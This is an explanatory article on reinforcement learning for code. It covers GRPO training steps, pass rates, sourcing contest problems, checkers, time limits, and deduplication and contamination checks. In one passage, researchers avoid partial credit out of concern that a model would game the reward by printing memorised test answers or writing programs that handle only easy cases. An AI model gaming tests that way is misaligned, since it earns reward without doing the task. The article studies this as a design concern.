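# Choosing and filtering programming problems by difficulty for reinforcement learning on code

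## How a model learns to program from test results

Reinforcement learning on code trains a language model to write working programs. The model attempts a programming problem several times, a computer runs each attempt against a set of tests, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Because no person reads the programs, developers steer the outcome largely through which problems they include, how good the tests are, and how hard the problems are for the model.

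Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's training. The model first learns to predict text, much of it code, and developers then fine-tune it on worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. The gain from reinforcement learning after that varies considerably. In *DeepCoder* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025), it raised a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, from 53.0% to 60.6%. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) from 21.7% to 46.7% of the points, and reinforcement learning added another 1.8 percentage points.

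### A contest problem

Much of the training material comes from programming contests, on sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder, because contest problems come with what is needed to grade solutions. The problem statement describes the task and the format of the input and output. Each problem also has limits on input size, running time and memory. One or two sample tests, printed with the statement, show a small input and its correct output. Tests hidden from contestants decide the verdict. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a team gets credit for a problem only when its program passes every hidden test. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives partial credit for subtasks. Reinforcement learning on code has mostly adopted the ICPC rule.

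Codeforces rates the difficulty of its problems on the same scale as its contestants, whose ratings work much like chess ratings. In the formula that Luo and colleagues used to place their model among human contestants, a contestant rated 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of finishing ahead. A problem's rating reflects how hard people found it, and the same problem may be much easier or harder for a particular model.

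In an invented problem called pair counting, the input is a list of up to 200,000 integers and a target k. The program must print, within two seconds, the number of pairs that sum to k. The sample test has the list 1, 5, 3, 3, 3 and k = 6. The answer is 4, because the 1 and the 5 form one pair and the three 3s form three pairs.

The obvious program checks every pair. A list of n numbers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 2 × 10¹⁰ for n = 200,000. At a billion steps a second, the program would need about 20 seconds, ten times the limit. A list of 1,000 numbers has only about 500,000 pairs, so the program finds the right answer almost at once. It therefore passes the small tests and fails the large ones. A faster program goes through the list once and keeps a table of how often each number has come up so far. When it reaches a number x, it looks up how many times k − x has already appeared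 and adds that to the total. This takes about 200,000 steps for n = 200,000.

Even the better program can fail. If all 200,000 numbers are 3 and k is 6, every pair counts, and the answer far exceeds 2.1 × 10⁹, the approximate maximum of the 32-bit integer that many C++ programmers would use out of habit. In *DRIVE*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say contest programming is distinctive because a solution must be logically correct, run fast enough and handle edge cases all at once, under strict limits.

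### One training step

The usual training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and used to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A second trained model, called the reward model, scored the answers. For code, tests score the programs instead, and the rest of the training step is the same.

The step begins with a batch of problems, and the model in its current state, called the policy, attempts each one several times. One complete attempt, from the reasoning to the finished program, is a rollout. The rollouts for one problem form a group of size G. Because the policy picks its words partly at random, the rollouts in a group differ, sometimes in a detail and sometimes in the whole approach. Ficek and colleagues drew 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems, which makes 1,024 programs per step. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng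 and colleagues (2026) used a 106-billion-parameter model and drew 64 rollouts for each of 128 problems, or 8,192 programs. With a 32-billion-parameter model, Zhu and colleagues used groups of 8 for a general set of contest problems and groups of 64 to 80 for a few very hard ones.

The verifier, which consists of the tests and the script that compares outputs, then extracts the program from the rollout and runs it in a sandbox (an environment closed off from the rest of the machine). It returns a reward of 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. *RefineRL* (2026) describes this pass-or-fail reward as the standard one in reinforcement learning on code. It gives no partial credit. If pair counting has 20 hidden tests and the first 12 are small, a program that checks every pair passes only those 12 and gets 0, the same reward as a program that does not compile.

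Some researchers give partial credit, which might seem fairer. The slow program could then earn 12/20 = 0.6, the fraction of tests it passes. *RefineRL* proposes squaring the fraction of tests passed before the first failure, which gives 0.36 here and makes the later tests count for more. Luo and colleagues decided against partial credit because they feared that the model would learn to print memorised answers to public tests, or settle for programs that handle only the simple cases. Because some problems have hundreds of tests, they ran only the 15 with the longest inputs, with a timeout of 6 to 12 seconds on each. For pair counting, this would keep all eight of the large tests, which the slow program fails, and drop five of the small ones.

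GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages. A rollout's advantage measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at pair counting. Two use the table and earn a reward of 1, and six check every pair and earn 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failed one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

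Implementations calculate the denominator slightly differently. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026), a study of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G and would give +1.62 and −0.54 for the same group. *OR Else* (2026) sets a small positive minimum for the standard deviation to prevent division by zero when all the rewards are equal. In that case, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

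An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a separate value model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and compares each rollout's reward with that prediction. GRPO instead uses the average reward of the group of attempts at the same problem, which saves the memory and computation that a value model requires. This matters for choosing problems because how much a rollout counts depends on how the policy's other attempts at that problem turned out.

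In the last part of the step, the trainer updates the policy. Every token of a rollout (a token is a word or a piece of one) receives that rollout's advantage. For each token the trainer computes the ratio ρ between its probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that produced it, and it adjusts the model to increase the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

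where clip holds ρ between the two bounds and ε is a small number. A positive advantage pushes the token's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. Once ρ has moved past the bound in the favoured direction, pushing further gains nothing, so a single batch cannot drag the policy very far. The original method also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Both Ficek and colleagues and Luo and colleagues dropped it.

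This method assigns credit coarsely. Every token in the six slow programs for pair counting becomes less likely, including the lines that read the input correctly. The method still works because it compares the slow programs with the successful ones. Both read the input correctly, so the changes in probability for those lines more or less cancel, while the changes for the table and the double loop do not. The signal for each token is weaker in long rollouts. Ficek and colleagues allowed up to 255,000 tokens per rollout, with a single score at the end, and they suggest this as one reason why reinforcement learning added so little in their case.

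### Pass rate and pass@k

The pass rate of a problem, p, is the probability that one rollout of a given model earns the reward. It depends on both the problem and the model, and it changes as the model trains. Pass rates can vary widely even among problems that a working programmer could solve quickly. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that their 12-billion-parameter Codex model had pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 on three such short Python exercises. Developers can't observe p directly, so they estimate it from a handful of rollouts. The group of eight above gives an estimate of 0.25.

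"Pass rate" can also mean the share of a problem's tests that one program passes. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) bases its pass-rate reward on this share, which gives programs partial credit. A program that passes 12 of 20 tests scores 0.6 by this measure but adds nothing to p, which counts only programs that pass every test.

A related quantity, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k rollouts solves the problem. For independent rollouts it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass@1 is simply p. The Codex exercise with a pass rate of 0.005 has a pass@100 of about 0.39, so a problem that looks hopeless in a few attempts may still be within the model's reach. When p is itself an estimate, putting it into this formula gives a biased answer. Chen and colleagues draw n rollouts, count the c correct ones, and use

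$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of selections of k rollouts that contain no success. For the pair-counting group, with n = 8 and c = 2, 15 of the 70 ways to choose four rollouts contain neither success. The estimate of pass@4 is therefore 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79, whereas the simple formula would give 0.68. Both measures can also be averaged over a benchmark's problems to give scores, which can change by different amounts. In the contest-programming stage of *Rufus-Air*, Chang and colleagues saw pass@1 on LiveCodeBench rise from 68.6% to 75.9%, while pass@8 rose only from 85.1% to 87.4%.

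### What the problem set decides

The problem set determines what training rewards, because the policy moves towards whatever the tests accept. If the hidden tests for pair counting used only small inputs, the slow program would earn full marks. Luo and colleagues tried several popular collections of coding problems and found that some were too easy for their model and others had flawed or missing tests. They report that the resulting uninformative or misleading rewards destabilised training.

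Generating rollouts was the bottleneck in the *DeepCoder* run, and running thousands of tests per step added to the time. Each step took between 1,200 and 2,500 seconds, and the whole run lasted two and a half weeks on 32 high-end graphics processors. The system has to generate and test programs for a problem whether or not the problem turns out to be useful. When Sha and colleagues picked mathematics problems at random, every rollout received the same reward in 38% of the groups in the first ten steps, so the policy learned nothing from those groups.

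An experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that the choice of problems can affect whether training improves a model or makes it worse. They trained the same fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model on different sets of contest problems and tested it on 166 others. Training on about 9,000 problems from open-source collections raised its pass@1 from 0.602 to 0.676. Training instead on 175 problems that had plenty of tests but weren't filtered by difficulty lowered it from 0.602 to 0.506. The two runs also had different limits on response length, so the problems may not account for the whole difference.

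The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) sets two conditions for training tasks in mathematics, software engineering and contest programming. The first is quality, which means "zero noise in their rewards". The task must be sound, and the verifier must reward only real solutions and always give the same answer the same mark. The second is suitable difficulty, which depends on the model being trained. A group's rewards should be neither nearly all 0 nor nearly all 1 for that model.

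Developers who build such a set from contest problems go through roughly the same stages. They gather problems and tests from contest sites and existing collections, then remove duplicates and any problems they will use to evaluate the model. They run solutions known to be right or wrong to check whether the tests distinguish between them. They have the model, and often a stronger one, attempt each problem, then drop those that look too easy or impossible. Some select again during training because the model's pass rates change as it improves, and some also plan the order of the problems. Few problems may remain after these stages. Ficek and colleagues began with 22,000, found reliable tests for about 4,000, and trained on 2,847.

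## Where the problems come from and which cannot be graded

Grading a program requires the problem's hidden tests and, for some problems, the program that the contest site uses to judge outputs. Contest sites publish most of their problem statements but much less of this grading material, so many training sets combine real statements with tests from another source. Developers exclude some problems at this stage because a stored answer is not enough to grade them.

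### What contest sites publish

Many of the problems come from five sites. Codeforces, AtCoder and CodeChef hold regular contests, Aizu Online Judge is a Japanese university's archive of problems, and LeetCode mainly serves people preparing for job interviews.

Codeforces and AtCoder also let visitors read other people's submissions and see which ones the judge accepted. *Codehacks* (2025), which collects inputs that Codeforces contestants wrote to break one another's programs, mentions an older dataset of 3,421,357 Codeforces programs in 28 languages. It also mentions a study of AtCoder's tests that took 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems from a single collection, or about 577 per problem. Rejected submissions are useful too, because good tests should fail them.

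The tests are harder to get. AtCoder has released complete test files for most of its contests. Codeforces shows the tests that a submission ran on, but it truncates long inputs. For pair counting, a visitor could copy the small tests in full, but a list of 200,000 numbers would be cut off after a few dozen. A collection that kept only complete tests would therefore keep the small ones, which the slow program passes. LeetCode shows users little beyond the sample tests and the test their program failed.

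For these reasons, as *CodeContests+* (2025) notes, open collections mostly rely on tests their builders created rather than the official ones. Developers who gather problems themselves may do better, since *Scaling Data Difficulty* (2026) finds more tests per problem in privately collected data than in open datasets.

### What the sites allow

Under AtCoder's *Terms of Use*, revised in June 2026, users own the programs they submit, while AtCoder or a third party owns the problem statements and other material in the service. The list of prohibited acts covers anything that may damage the service or that AtCoder considers inappropriate, but it does not name scraping, the automated copying of web pages. With a user's consent, AtCoder may give or sell that user's submissions to AI developers as training data.

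AtCoder has since used that last clause. It announced that it would license submitted source code, including programs from past contests, to AI companies from August 2026, and said it needed the scheme to keep contests free. Users had a month before the scheme began to opt out, either for all their submissions or for individual ones, and those who did not are in practice treated as consenting. A developer could use the licensed programs as worked solutions or to check tests, but reinforcement learning also needs problem statements and tests, which the announcement does not cover.

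AtCoder specifies who owns a submission, but Oleg B. reports in *CodeChef intellectual property rights?* searching CodeChef's terms for a clause that leaves ownership with the competitors and finding none.

*Codeforces materials usage license*, by the site's founder, MikeMirzayanov, lets anyone republish problem statements in open sources as long as a link to Codeforces appears nearby. It forbids this on sites with automatic judging, and it bars those sites from using Codeforces tests, checkers or test generators to publish problems. MikeMirzayanov calls it version 0.1, and he seems to have had rival judging sites in mind. A private training run also judges programs automatically, but it does not publish problems. A public dataset that bundles statements, tests and a grading script comes closer to what the license forbids.

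Scraping Codeforces may violate the site's terms. WuHongxun, a Codeforces user, argued in a forum post that language-model researchers were already scraping the site and that it should license a complete dataset to them, with checkers and tests. Another user replied that scraping without permission breaks the site's terms, citing two clauses that forbid any use that may damage the site or that affects other people's access. The quoted clauses do not mention scraping, so this is one reader's interpretation, although a third user did complain that crawlers add to the server load during contests. WuHongxun doubted that Codeforces could prove a violation, especially against a developer who uses the data only for reinforcement learning. In that case the model trains on programs it wrote itself, so the training data need not include contestants' code.

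Some developers pay for access to problems. Reflection took some of the contest problems for its Beam model from open-source collections and licensed others from online coding platforms.

### From contest sites to training sets

Most researchers start from existing collections, such as APPS (2021), CodeContests (2022) and TACO (2023). CodeContests draws on Aizu, AtCoder, CodeChef, Codeforces and HackerEarth, and includes submissions in Python, Java and C++. It is still in use. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on the about 12,200 CodeContests problems that remained after malformed ones were removed.

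Luo and colleagues tried APPS, TACO and CodeContests for their 14-billion-parameter DeepCoder model. They found some collections too easy, including KodCode and a set of LeetCode problems. Their final set, released in April 2025, has about 24,000 problems, all from existing datasets. Two thirds come from SYNTHETIC-1, a dataset by the company Prime Intellect, and most of the rest come from a verified version of TACO. The set also includes 600 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to July 2024, and they kept later ones for evaluation.

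In 2026, Chang and colleagues assembled 29,405 problems for the 106-billion-parameter Rufus-Air model, and half of them are synthetic rewrites.

| Training set | Source | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | SYNTHETIC-1 | 16,000 | 66% |
| DeepCoder | TACO Verified | 7,500 | 31% |
| DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench | 600 | 2% |
| Rufus-Air | EvolveCoder (rewritten problems) | 14,743 | 50% |
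| Rufus-Air | Nemotron (contest problems) | 9,393 | 32% |
| Rufus-Air | Dolci (mixed) | 3,109 | 11% |
| Rufus-Air | ADR (problems tagged by technique) | 2,160 | 7% |

The EvolveCoder problems come from TACO, APPS, Codeforces and other open collections, and their makers strengthened the tests to catch wrong programs. The Nemotron problems come mostly from Codeforces, with smaller numbers from AtCoder, Aizu, CodeChef and other sites. Across all four sources, Codeforces is the largest platform, with about 8,700 problems, or 30% of the set. These counts exclude every problem that Chang and colleagues' model solved in all four trial attempts, so a source of mostly easy problems would have a smaller share here than it had before this filtering.

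Rewriting often changes the form of a problem as well as its wording. The EvolveCoder problems all ask for a named function, and a test calls that function and checks the value it returns. The pair-counting problem, for example, would ask for a function that takes the list and k, and the sample test would check that it returns 4 for the list 1, 5, 3, 3, 3 and k = 6. Problems that ask for a function make up 53.2% of the Rufus-Air set. In the rest, as on Codeforces, the program reads from standard input and writes to standard output.

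Rewriting problems makes a set larger without necessarily adding many new ideas. A Codeforces problem could enter the Rufus-Air set once through Nemotron and again, in different words, through EvolveCoder. The set therefore probably has fewer than 29,405 distinct underlying problems, though Chang and colleagues do not estimate the number.

Other developers avoid generated problems. The MicroCoder set in *Scaling Data Difficulty* has 13,300 problems, all from real contests. Some come from the open collections TACO and OlympicCoder, and the developers collected the rest themselves. The largest sources are Aizu, AtCoder, CodeChef and Kattis, which differ from the main sources for Rufus-Air.

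Collections also reuse one another's problems. *PaCoRe* (2026) describes a set that combines about 29,000 problems from sources such as TACO and the USA Computing Olympiad with about 14,000 from recent open datasets, including DeepCoder's.

### Problems that plain comparison cannot grade

The simplest verifier runs the program on each test input and compares what it prints with a stored answer. This works for pair counting because every input has exactly one right answer. It fails if the problem instead asks for any two numbers in the list that sum to k. For the list 1, 5, 3, 3, 3 and k = 6, "1 5", "5 1" and "3 3" are all correct, but if the stored answer is "1 5", the verifier rejects the other two.

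Suppose the policy makes eight correct attempts at this problem, but only two match the stored answers on every test. The rewards are the same as in the earlier pair-counting group, so the two matching programs get advantages of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The update then makes six correct programs less likely because they listed their answers differently. If a problem allowed many more valid answers, such as one that asks for any valid seating plan for 1,000 guests, probably no attempt would match, and the problem would look impossibly hard.

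Contest sites solve this with a checker, a program that reads the input and the output and decides whether the output is valid. For the example above, it would confirm that both numbers are in the list, that they sum to k, and that the list contains the number twice if the two are equal. Developers often lack the original checkers. WuHongxun says that many papers that use Codeforces data report missing material, including checkers.

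A developer without the original checker can write a new one or drop the problem, and *PaCoRe* describes both. Its developers first automatically match the outputs in a problem's tests to a ready-made checker from testlib, a library that many Codeforces problem setters use. If a problem needs a custom checker, they either have a language model write one or skip the problem. They also had to extend the standard integer checker to 64-bit numbers. Pair counting would need this change because its answers can be too large for 32 bits.

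A common quality check can miss problems with several valid answers. Luo and colleagues keep a problem only if its official solution passes all the tests. If that solution generated the stored answers, it will match them even if other answers are valid. Chang and colleagues require at least one success from another model, GPT-OSS-120B. This is a better safeguard because that model cannot see which valid answers the official solution tends to print. Even so, a problem can still pass if one valid answer is the natural one to print and GPT-OSS-120B prints it.

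A verifier that only compares files cannot grade interactive problems, because the judge must reply to the program while it runs. In a typical one, the program must find a secret number between 1 and a billion using at most 30 queries of the form "is it larger than x?". Each reply depends on the query, so a fixed input file cannot supply the replies. The developer would have to run a second program alongside each rollout to provide them.

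Other problems fail because the policy does not get everything it needs. Some statements depend on a picture, which a text-only model cannot see. Some sites, such as LeetCode, give users a template with a class or function to complete, and their judge supplies the surrounding code. A program that reads from standard input does not work with such a judge, and the template may be missing from the dataset. Tests that call a named function, like those in the EvolveCoder problems, solve this in the simpler cases.

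For Beam, Reflection removed statements that relied on images and statements that contradicted the reward, for instance by offering partial credit. A policy that followed such a statement might write a program that handles only the easier cases and earn no reward. Reflection also checked that each comparison script matched its problem's rules on capitalization, spacing and numerical precision. If a statement accepts any answer within a millionth of the true value, a script that compares text would reject 0.333333 when the stored answer is 0.3333333. Reflection lists getting the scoring rules right and telling hard problems from broken ones among its main difficulties with contest problems.

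These exclusions probably affect some kinds of problem more than others. Constructive problems, which ask for an object such as an arrangement, a graph or a schedule that meets certain conditions, usually have many valid answers, so they need checkers. Interactive problems often test adaptive search, in which each step depends on the last reply. Geometry problems may be excluded for two reasons, since their statements often come with figures and their answers are often decimals. Problems whose answer is a single whole number, such as a count, a minimum cost or a longest length, are the easiest to grade by plain comparison.

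Leaving out problems that need a checker may narrow the range of algorithms less than the range of tasks. There are often several shortest routes between two cities, but they all have the same length, so a policy can still learn shortest-path algorithms from problems that ask only for the length. It gets less practice in recovering the route and printing it correctly. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues break down their whole set by algorithm, so the size of the effect in their training data is unknown.

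### Time limits and programming languages

A problem with sound tests may still be impossible to solve within the time limit in one programming language. Contest organisers often set time limits with C++ in mind, and Python runs many of the same calculations far more slowly. Suppose the best known method for a problem takes a billion simple steps and the limit is two seconds. A C++ program running a billion steps a second finishes in one second, but a Python program fifty times slower takes 50 seconds. Every Python rollout then gets a reward of 0, even if it found the right method, so the policy learns nothing from the problem. Pair counting is unaffected because the table method finishes in about a hundredth of a second even in Python.

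A developer can raise the time limit, as Luo and colleagues did in effect with their timeouts of 6 to 12 seconds, but a generous limit may let inefficient programs pass. For example, if the longest list in the pair-counting problem had 100,000 numbers, a C++ program that checks every pair would need about five seconds. It would fail under the original two-second limit but pass under a six-second one.

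The Rufus-Air problems are all for Python. Requiring GPT-OSS-120B to solve each problem at least once should also remove from training any problem that no Python program can solve within the time limit, even if it would have made a good C++ exercise.

Beam's contest problems do not prescribe a language, since a program only has to read from standard input and write to standard output, but some had time limits that seemed to suit languages faster than Python. For these, Reflection generated a reference solution in Python and allowed only C++ if that solution's running time was far outside the normal range. All the problems could be attempted in C++, and 70% could also be attempted in Python. During training, the system picked the language at random. If it chose evenly between the two wherever both were allowed, about 65% of the attempts were in C++. The method depends on the quality of the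 reference solution, because an inefficient Python program may run too slowly on a problem that a better one could solve in time.

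## Removing duplicates and problems used for evaluation

Merging several collections of problems usually creates duplicates. Some problems may also appear in a benchmark that will later be used to evaluate the trained model. Software easily finds word-for-word copies, but it is much worse at finding problems that have been translated or rewritten with a different story.

### How copies arise

Open collections often include problems from earlier ones. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) introduced CodeContests, which combines problems scraped from Codeforces with two older datasets, Description2Code and CodeNet. *TACO* (2023) combines CodeContests, APPS and Description2Code with newly collected problems. APPS also draws on Codeforces, as *CodeElo* (2025) notes, so the same Codeforces problem can come into TACO from at least two sources. A developer who combines TACO with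 CodeContests may get a third copy.

Contest sites also contain duplicate problems. Codeforces often runs an easier and a harder contest at the same time with some problems in common, and each copy of a shared problem gets its own number. It also hosts online mirrors of contests held elsewhere, whose problems may appear on other sites. *Predicting Tags For Programming Tasks by Combining Textual And Source Code Data* (2023), a study of 5,981 Codeforces problems, reports finding repeated statements and removing 18 problems while dealing with duplicates.

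Developers also create duplicates when they process the data. *Scaling Data Difficulty* describes translating Japanese problems from Aizu into English. If another collection already has an English version, the two versions will probably differ in most sentences. Rewritten problems, such as those that make up half of the Rufus-Air set, are even harder to match with their originals.

### What duplicates do to training and evaluation

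Duplicates give some problems extra weight. In the contest-programming stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues drew 128 problems per step for 23 steps and 64 per step after that, and kept the model from step 33. By then the policy had attempted about 3,600 problems, or 12% of the set. If the order was random, a problem with five copies had about a 48% chance of being drawn at least once, compared with 12% for a problem with one copy. A few repeats probably do little harm, since many training runs go through their problems several times. But the developer did not choose which problems to repeat, and well-known old problems have had the most time to spread between collections.

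Contamination, the presence of evaluation problems or near copies of them in the training data, is more serious. A policy that has been trained on pair counting for several steps will probably solve it in the evaluation, even if it has become no better at other problems. Contamination can also mislead a developer who compares training sets by benchmark scores, since one set may produce higher scores only because it contains more of the benchmark.

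Some developers also keep the problems for reinforcement learning separate from those for fine-tuning. Otherwise the model could earn rewards by recalling a worked solution from fine-tuning.

### Exact matches

The strictest method uses a hash function, which turns a text into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code, and different texts almost never do. Chang and colleagues put each statement in lower case, standardised its spacing, hashed it with SHA-256 and removed problems with matching codes. They also hashed just the first 400 characters of each statement to look for LiveCodeBench problems in their training set. This catches copies with different endings, for instance because one collection dropped the notes after the sample tests.

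Hashing is fast and rarely removes a problem by mistake, but it misses any copy that differs by even one character. Contest statements are full of formulas, which collections store in different ways. The maximum list length in pair counting might appear as `200000`, `2*10^5` or `2 \cdot 10^5`. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024) warns that exact matching would miss much of the overlap between CodeContests and TACO because of such differences.

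*Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) compared hashes of its training problems with those of HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python exercises. It found no matches and concluded that the dataset contained no leaked benchmark problems, but the check only rules out exact copies, so reworded benchmark problems could remain.

Matching web addresses or contest problem numbers can find duplicates even when their text is formatted differently or translated. This takes little compute, but both collections must have recorded the source. It fails when a site has published the same problem under two numbers, and a rewritten problem may have no address.

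### Shared phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters. Two problem statements that share a long n-gram probably have a common origin, even if the rest of the text differs. Some developers remove training problems that share a 9-gram with a benchmark problem, and also check for matching web addresses.

The length of the run matters because contest statements use many stock sentences. "The first line of the input contains an integer n" has ten words, so a filter that acted on a single nine-word match would treat two unrelated problems containing it as copies. The sentence has only 49 characters, so a filter on 60-character runs would ignore it. Chang and colleagues compared their training problems with the 1,055 problems in version 6 of LiveCodeBench and found no pair that shared at least five 60-character runs. Because the runs overlap, one shared passage of 64 characters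 is enough to produce five.

A search of the fine-tuning data for shorter, eight-word phrases from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, flagged 11,874 samples. The researchers inspected these by hand, traced the matches to generic testing code from a single task, and kept the samples.

*Scaling Data Difficulty* sets a limit of 0.22 on 16-gram similarity between training and test problems. About 3% of its AtCoder training problems exceeded the limit when compared with LiveCodeBench, which also uses AtCoder problems, but none was identical to a test problem. The paper presents this as evidence that the check is comprehensive. The result shows that the limit is cautious enough to flag problems that are not exact copies, but not how many reworded copies fall below 0.22.

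### Jaccard similarity and MinHash

Jaccard similarity measures how much two sets overlap. If A is the set of n-grams in one statement and B the set in another, it is the number of n-grams that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The similarity score is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. For Beam, Reflection used sets of character 7-grams. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection excluded a training sample if its similarity to another training sample reached 0.95. For comparisons with evaluation samples, it lowered the threshold to 0.80 to catch more possible contamination. The lower threshold makes sense because wrongly dropping one training problem does little harm, while a leaked evaluation problem can distort the result the developer reports.

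A statement of 1,000 characters has 994 overlapping 7-grams. If they are all different, changing one character in the middle replaces seven of them, so the two versions share 987 of 1,001 distinct 7-grams, a similarity of 0.986. Ten such changes, spread well apart, lower the similarity to 924/1,064, or 0.87. Reflection's settings would then keep both versions as training problems, but would exclude the training copy if the other belonged to an evaluation. In this example, two versions still count as duplicates after up to three scattered changes at the 0.95 threshold used within the training set, and after up to 15 at the 0.80 threshold used against evaluations. Two copies of a statement with many formulas could differ in more than 15 places just because their collections format mathematics differently.

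Comparing every pair of texts takes too long in a large collection. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter, calculates that a million documents form half a trillion pairs, which would take almost six days to compare at a microsecond per pair. A set of 30,000 contest problems has only about 450 million pairs, which would take less than eight minutes at that speed. Reflection's pool, however, had several million tasks from many fields.

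MinHash reduces each text to a short signature. It puts all possible 7-grams in a random order and records the first one that each problem statement contains. Two statements get the same record only if, among the 7-grams that occur in at least one of them, the one that comes first occurs in both. Each of these 7-grams is equally likely to come first, so the probability that the records agree is exactly the fraction that occur in both statements, which is the Jaccard similarity. A program repeats this with perhaps 100 random orders, using hash functions in place of real shuffling, and the 100 records form the signature.

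Locality-sensitive hashing then finds likely duplicates without comparing all the signatures. It divides each signature into b bands of r records and retrieves a pair of statements if they agree on every record in at least one band. For two statements with similarity s, the probability of agreement throughout one band is sʳ. The probability that they fail to agree in every band is (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, so the probability of retrieval is

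$$1-(1-s^r)^b$$

The textbook works this out for 20 bands of five records:

| Similarity s | Agreement in one given band | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.047 |
| 0.4 | 0.010 | 0.186 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.470 |
| 0.6 | 0.078 | 0.802 |
| 0.7 | 0.168 | 0.975 |
| 0.8 | 0.328 | 0.9996 |

With these settings, the method misses only about one in 3,000 pairs at a similarity of 0.8 and retrieves about one in 20 at 0.3. Retrieving an unrelated pair does little harm if the program then checks it, and Reflection calculated the exact Jaccard similarity of every retrieved pair before accepting a match. This check can't recover pairs that the search missed. Using more bands or shorter ones reduces the number of missed copies but requires more comparisons.

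Even a perfect search would find only texts that share wording. According to the Beam report, paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents can have low Jaccard similarity. For example, a 300-character question copied into a 6,000-character document would have a similarity of only about 0.05.

### Comparing meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings as vectors, and equals 1 when the directions are the same. Comparing problems this way can find copies that share little exact wording, but someone still has to decide which similar pairs are the same problem.

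Chang and colleagues used both phrase matching and embedding search to look for benchmark problems, mainly in mathematics, in the fine-tuning data for their 106-billion-parameter model. An exhaustive comparison of eight-word phrases found 26 contaminated pairs, and an embedding search followed by manual review found 42 more. Most of the 68 pairs were verbatim or lightly reformatted problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, so phrase matching missed many copies that a person would recognise at once.

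Developers can also check for duplicates by running solutions to one problem on the tests of another. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* used this check to find training problems in CodeContests that overlapped with TACO's test set. For each pair of problems with a sentence-embedding similarity of at least 0.8, the researchers ran up to five solutions to the TACO problem on all the tests of the CodeContests problem. Of the 7,238 CodeContests problems that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had solved, 288, or 4%, overlapped with the TACO test set. This method would miss a rewrite that changes the input format, such as the EvolveCoder version that asks for a function.

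*Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* flags pairs of training problems with a cosine similarity above 0.90, then uses a 27-billion-parameter language model to judge whether they are functionally identical. The second step matters because a small change can produce a different problem. For example, a version of pair counting with at most 1,000 numbers would read almost the same as the original, but the slow program would solve it.

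Some developers rely on a similarity threshold alone. *ExecVerify* (2026), which trains models to reason about how code runs, compares each synthetic training question with its benchmarks, using a threshold of 0.95. No question exceeded it, so the researchers removed nothing and considered the dataset "effectively contamination-free". They took this protocol from the developers of KodCode, a collection of synthetic problems. *ReMaRL* (2026) later audited a 10,000-problem subset of KodCode prepared for reinforcement learning and found a near-duplicate of a HumanEval exercise. It set aside 156 problems as a precaution, though these include uncertain matches and common beginner exercises. It also found no filter for benchmark overlap in the data-loading code it could check from other projects that used the subset. One project required at least three tests per problem, but this would not exclude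 the near-duplicate, which has six.

Reflection combined MinHash on contest statements with agents (language models that can use tools) that looked for each problem's canonical number, where one existed. Once an agent has identified the original problem, differently worded copies share the same number, so strict matching can detect them. This depends on the agent finding the right original, and a newly invented variant may not have one.

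### The same task under a new story

Suppose a shop sells up to 200,000 gifts, and a customer with a voucher for k coins wants to buy exactly two and spend the whole amount. The program must print how many different pairs the customer could choose. The same program solves this problem and the earlier pair-counting problem, but the two statements share hardly any phrases.

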